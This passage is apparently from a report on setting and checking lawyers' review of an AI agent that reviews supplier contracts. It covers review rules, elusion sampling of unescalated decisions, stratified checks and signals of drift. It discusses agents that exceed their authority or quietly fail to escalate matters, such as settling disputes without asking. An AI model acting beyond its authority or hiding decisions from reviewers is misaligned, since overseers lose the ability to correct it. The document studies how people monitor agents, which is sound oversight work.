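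An evaluator could test whether checking causes the improvement by running the same model several times on the same matters and requiring a check in a random half of the runs. The evaluator should also report how many correct decisions the check turned into wrong ones, since telling an agent to look again may affect it much as a user's disagreement does.

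## Setting human review from the results and checking it in use

Once the general counsel has test results for the agent that reviews supplier contracts, she has to decide how much of its work a lawyer will read. Under full review, a lawyer checks every decision before it takes effect. Under sampled review, a lawyer deals with what the agent escalates and later checks a random sample of the rest. She can also choose not to use the agent for a task.

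She should set the amount of human review separately for each kind of task, because an agent may handle payment terms well and liability caps badly. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 also ties the amount of checking to the tool and the specific task, and accepts less checking where earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis" for relying on the results.

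### Matching the review rule to the results

| Review rule | Results that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Full review | The agent's work is useful, but it misses too many escalations or the test was too small to tell. Lawyers can find its errors faster than they could do the work themselves. |
| Escalated items plus a sample | The agent committed no authority breaches in repeated runs, and its rate of missed escalations is below the company's limit for every type of matter, even at the top of the margin of error. |
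| No use | The agent still exceeds its authority after the company has corrected its instructions, or a lawyer would have to redo the work to find its errors. |

The company can derive its limit from its cost ratio. If a missed escalation costs 50 times as much as a review, reviewing 100 unescalated decisions covers its cost when at least two of them are missed escalations, so the limit is 2%. If the lawyer would catch only 80% of the missed escalations, the limit rises to 2.5%. If the cost ratio is 200 and the lawyer catches them all, the limit is 0.5%.

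Some decisions need full review however low the error rate is. Sampled review finds errors after they have taken effect, which is too late if the agent has sent privileged advice to the other side. Where a regulator expects a lawyer to approve every output, good results do not make sampled review permissible.

According to Williams, the New York court system's interim policy applies the no-use rule to a whole class of work by treating general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research. He adds that even full review is not enough for some tasks, because a lawyer cannot find omissions just by reading the draft. If the company asks an agent to list every claim it might have against a supplier, the lawyer can find a missing claim only by going through the file again.

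Even an agent with excellent test results should start under full human review. The first few hundred real decisions then show whether the legal matters in the test resembled the company's own work.

### What a vendor's test can support

A company without its own test may be tempted to rely on the vendor's. Thomson Reuters has described CoCoBench, its test of CoCounsel Legal, in two posts by Tyler Alexander, who leads its work on the product's reliability.

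In May, *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) described hundreds of tasks written by attorneys, including a fixed core set for tracking performance over time. Each task has a request in a practitioner's words, supporting documents and a model answer that attorneys drafted and reviewed. Evaluators check the final work and whether each cited source supports the claim it is cited for. More than 100 legal experts contributed, and Thomson Reuters puts the legal and engineering work at over 15,000 hours.

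*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reported results in August for 50 tasks that would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each on average. In one task, the agent receives only an antitrust complaint and must write the client a memo on the claims and possible defences. Experienced attorneys judged the work on correctness, completeness, readability and fitness for professional use. CoCounsel Legal finished each task in under eight minutes, not counting the time a lawyer would need to check the work.

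The posts do not say how many attorneys graded the work, how often they agreed or whether they knew which answers came from the system. They report that the attorneys preferred the system's answer on nearly 40% of tasks, but give no error rates, no count of answers that were unfit for use and no results on whether the system asked for missing facts or handed over decisions. As a vendor's account, CoCoBench suggests that the system can carry a long assignment through to a finished memo, but it gives a general counsel no basis for reading less of the agent's work.

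### Checking what the agent did not escalate

Under sampled review, the general counsel receives only the issues the agent chose to escalate. If the agent escalates ten issues and wrongly accepts an eleventh, she receives the same ten messages as she would if only ten had needed escalation. However good the messages are, she cannot tell the two cases apart unless someone checks the decisions the agent made without escalating.

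Litigators have a similar problem in electronic discovery, where each side searches large collections of emails and files for documents relevant to the case. The documents that the search leaves out are called the null set, and nobody reads most of them. In an elusion test, a reviewer takes a random sample of the null set and counts how many documents are relevant. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a ruling that such a test was reasonable and proportional. In a 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, an Illinois patent case, the court-appointed special master, Favro, called the test standard practice and gave a typical sample size of 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

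For a legal agent, the null set is every decision it did not escalate. The company draws a random sample, and a lawyer decides each item from the file and the playbook without seeing what the agent chose. If the true rate of missed escalations is p, the chance of finding none in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound when the sample contains no missed escalations = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

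For 300 items, the bound is about 1%. It rises if the sample contains any missed escalations.

| Missed escalations in 300 items | Observed rate | 95% upper bound (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |

With a limit of 2%, the agent would pass with one missed escalation and narrowly fail with two. The calculation assumes the decisions are independent, so 300 decisions from 300 contracts are stronger evidence than 300 decisions from eight contracts.

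An agent can miss a large share of the decisions it should escalate even when the rate of missed escalations among the decisions it keeps is low. Suppose it correctly escalates 100 decisions in a quarter and keeps 10,000. If the upper bound on that rate is 1%, the agent may have missed up to 100 escalations and so caught only half of the decisions that needed a lawyer. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, similarly warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. The company should therefore also count the correct escalations.

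Williams objects to applying statistics from document review to generated text. He argues that a discovery search has a fixed set of documents, whereas a memo is a single piece of writing, and a judgement about one memo does not extend to the next. This is a good reason not to use an elusion test to measure the quality of memos. The objection is weaker for playbook decisions, because the company can compare two drafts of a contract, list every change and check whether the agent had authority to accept each one.

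That list has to come from the contracts, because an agent that overlooked a change will not have recorded a decision about it, and a sample drawn from the agent's log would miss these errors. Some missed escalations don't involve a clause, such as a limitation deadline that follows from two emails. A lawyer needs to review a few whole matters from the beginning to find those.

### When a low overall rate hides a cluster

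The Illinois case shows how an elusion test can mislead. Deal Genius, the company producing the documents, sampled 2,397 from its null set and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Its opponent then proposed a search combining two people's names with words describing the product. The search returned 28 documents from the null set, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro concluded that the 0.08% rate might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

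The same thing could happen with the 10,000 decisions the agent kept. If 50 of them concerned settlement offers and the agent should have escalated all 50, the overall rate of missed escalations would be only 0.5%. A random sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of including none of the 50. The general counsel would then have a correct upper bound of 1% on the overall rate, but would not know from the sample that the agent settles disputes without asking.

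Stratified sampling reduces this risk. The company divides the decisions by type of matter and samples from each group, checking every item in small groups where errors are serious. In this less extreme example, the agent missed only some of the escalations in disputes.

| Type of matter | Unescalated decisions | Checked | Missed escalations found | Rate of missed escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
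| Routine supply contracts | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | At most 1.0% |
| Contracts involving personal data | 950 | 150 | 1 | At most 3.1% |
| Disputes | 50 | 50 | 3 | 6% |

The two upper bounds are at 95% confidence, while the figure for disputes is exact because the lawyer checked all of them. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of about nine missed escalations in 10,000 decisions, or 0.09%. Although this overall rate is low, the table shows that disputes need full review. With a limit of 2%, contracts involving personal data also need full review until a larger sample shows that their rate is low enough.

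Stratifying takes more work, because each group needs its own sample. It also helps only with the groups someone thought to separate. A targeted search can find others, as in the Illinois case. A lawyer could search the decisions the agent did not escalate for words such as "settle" or "exclusive", and report the results separately because they are not a random sample.

### Whether reviewers catch an agent's errors

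Full review protects the company only if the reviewers find the mistakes. The closest controlled evidence comes from Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They trained 66 law students to review debt-collection cases in which a creditor wanted judgment because the defendant had not responded. The students checked each case against seven legal requirements. Randomly chosen students also saw an AI tool's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the file.

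The students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool got right. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

The results are weaker for the most serious defects. In 11 of the 204 reviews in each group, the case had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether. Students with the tool rejected nine of these but still accepted two, and students without it rejected eight. The difference of one is too small to show an effect.

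Practising lawyers may do better than the students because of their experience, or worse because they have less time. The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, while the Los Angeles court's own attorneys average about four minutes. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements studied, although the researchers found that six should have failed. The tool gave a recommendation on every requirement, so the students always knew where to look, but a lawyer reading an agent's redline must also notice issues that the agent never raised.

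Reports from practice suggest which errors lawyers miss. Some public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), however, describes a filing that cited non-existent cases, which neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed. The court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. A written policy does not guarantee a proper review either. Williams cites a case in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's policy required independent verification.

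The way an agent presents its work may affect how well people check it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a fact-checking study in which showing reviewers only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, while showing them the AI's verdict led to over-reliance. An escalation note could therefore give the general counsel the fee, the cap and the playbook limit before the agent's recommendation, though nobody appears to have tested this with lawyers.

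Reviewers can also introduce errors. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a randomised study of about 100 law students in which those with weak memos often improved them by revising with AI, but some with strong memos made them worse. An evaluator should therefore grade both the agent's draft and the lawyer's final version.

### How many escalations a lawyer can handle

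No published figure appears to exist for how many escalations a lawyer can review in a day before attention drops. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on agents that write and run code, argues that every escalation uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the safest policy is to escalate only some decisions. For example, an agent might make 500 decisions a day, ten of them with serious errors. If it escalates 50 decisions, including eight of the ten with errors, and the lawyer catches 90% of the errors in front of her, she stops about seven. If it escalates all 500 and her catch rate falls to 50%, she stops five.

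The best data on attention over time also come from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the study did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it.

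A company can measure its own lawyers' capacity by planting known errors among the escalations, such as a note that misstates the monthly fee, and removing them before anyone acts on them. If a lawyer catches nine in ten planted errors when she reviews 20 escalations a day but only six in ten when she reviews 40, she needs a second reviewer well before her load reaches 40. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a survey of 380 Indian law students for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, although this doesn't establish that the experience caused them to check more.

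*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and keeping review away from anyone who benefits from approval. In the supplier case, the manager who wants the deal signed should not check the redline.

### Whether checking cancels the saving

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, doubts that generative AI saves lawyers much, because they must spend the time they gain on checking its output. eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) gives his argument as a formula:

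net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

The formula is hard to dispute, but it does not show which side is larger. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* points out that the paper offers no new empirical evidence. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* says that correcting AI work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, but that newer evidence is starting to favour AI. Worledge and colleagues' students saved about a quarter of their time, after counting the time they chose to spend checking.

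How much lawyer time the agent saves depends heavily on the number of contracts. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer three hours without the agent and two hours under full review. Under sampled review, the lawyer spends 20 minutes per contract on escalations, plus ten minutes checking each of 300 sampled decisions.

| Lawyer time per quarter | 1,000 contracts | 20 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 3,000 hours | 60 hours |
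| Full review | 2,000 hours | 40 hours |
| Escalated items plus a sample | 383 hours | 57 hours |

The sample takes 50 hours however many contracts there are. That is a small part of the total for the large team, but the small team would spend more time on sampled review than on full review. The small team should keep reading everything, or build up its sample over a year if the agent stays the same.

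### Signals to watch between tests

Ordinary records can give an early warning between samples, but each has more than one explanation.

| Signal | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The escalation rate falls | The agent has started to miss escalations | The contracts may be simpler, or the company may have widened the agent's authority |
| Lawyers override the agent less often | The agent has improved | The lawyers may have stopped reading closely |
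| Late escalations increase | The agent notices issues too slowly | Suppliers may be sending changes closer to the deadline |
| The mix of matters changes | The test no longer resembles the work | A broad label such as "supply contract" may hide a new kind of deal |

A steady overall escalation rate can also hide a problem. Suppose 90% of decisions come from routine contracts, where the agent escalates 5%, and 10% come from contracts involving personal data, where it escalates 35%. The overall rate is 8%. If the share involving personal data doubles to 20%, the overall rate should rise to 11%. If it stays at 8%, the agent may be escalating only 20% of decisions in those contracts, and a chart of the overall rate would not show the drop. The company should therefore track the escalation rate for each type of matter separately.

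The count of late escalations is also incomplete, because it excludes issues the agent never raised. An agent that stopped reporting difficult deadlines would appear more punctual. The company should measure delay from when the relevant document entered the file, and check the random sample for deadlines the agent did not report.

Override rates are easier to interpret alongside data on how the lawyers work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, and for reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs also need careful interpretation, since an experienced lawyer may be faster because she knows the playbook. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's usage data, which suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval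 more often but also interrupt them more often. A company that tracked only approvals could wrongly conclude that these users had stopped paying attention.

### When to test again

A new model needs the full test, including the matched pairs and repeated runs, and the agent should return to full review until it passes. Samples from the old model no longer count. If a company has checked 200 decisions by the old model and 100 by the new one without finding a missed escalation, the upper bound on the rate of missed escalations is about 3%, based on the 100 alone, instead of 1%. The same rules apply after a major change to the agent's instructions or search tools.

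The model can also change while keeping the same name. Williams notes that performance is often unstable within a named version, so the company should ask its vendor for notice of updates and test the agent every week on a small, fixed set of matters. A full retest should include some new matters, because developers may have adjusted the agent to suit the old ones. *From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025) lists rotating test data among Thomson Reuters' own methods.

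A change to the playbook usually needs a narrower test. If the company lowers the minimum liability cap from twelve months' fees to nine, the evaluator should change the reference labels, build new pairs on either side of nine months and rerun some unrelated decisions to check whether the edit affected them. An agent that still escalates a ten-month cap may be working from an old copy of the playbook. That unnecessary escalation only wastes the general counsel's time, but if the company later raises the minimum back to twelve months, using an outdated copy would let the agent accept a cap it has no authority to approve.

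A new statute or court ruling can make an agent's decisions wrong even if the agent hasn't changed, so the company should also test the decisions that the new law affects. When the company gives the agent a new type of matter, such as employment contracts, it should treat this as a new task and begin with full review.
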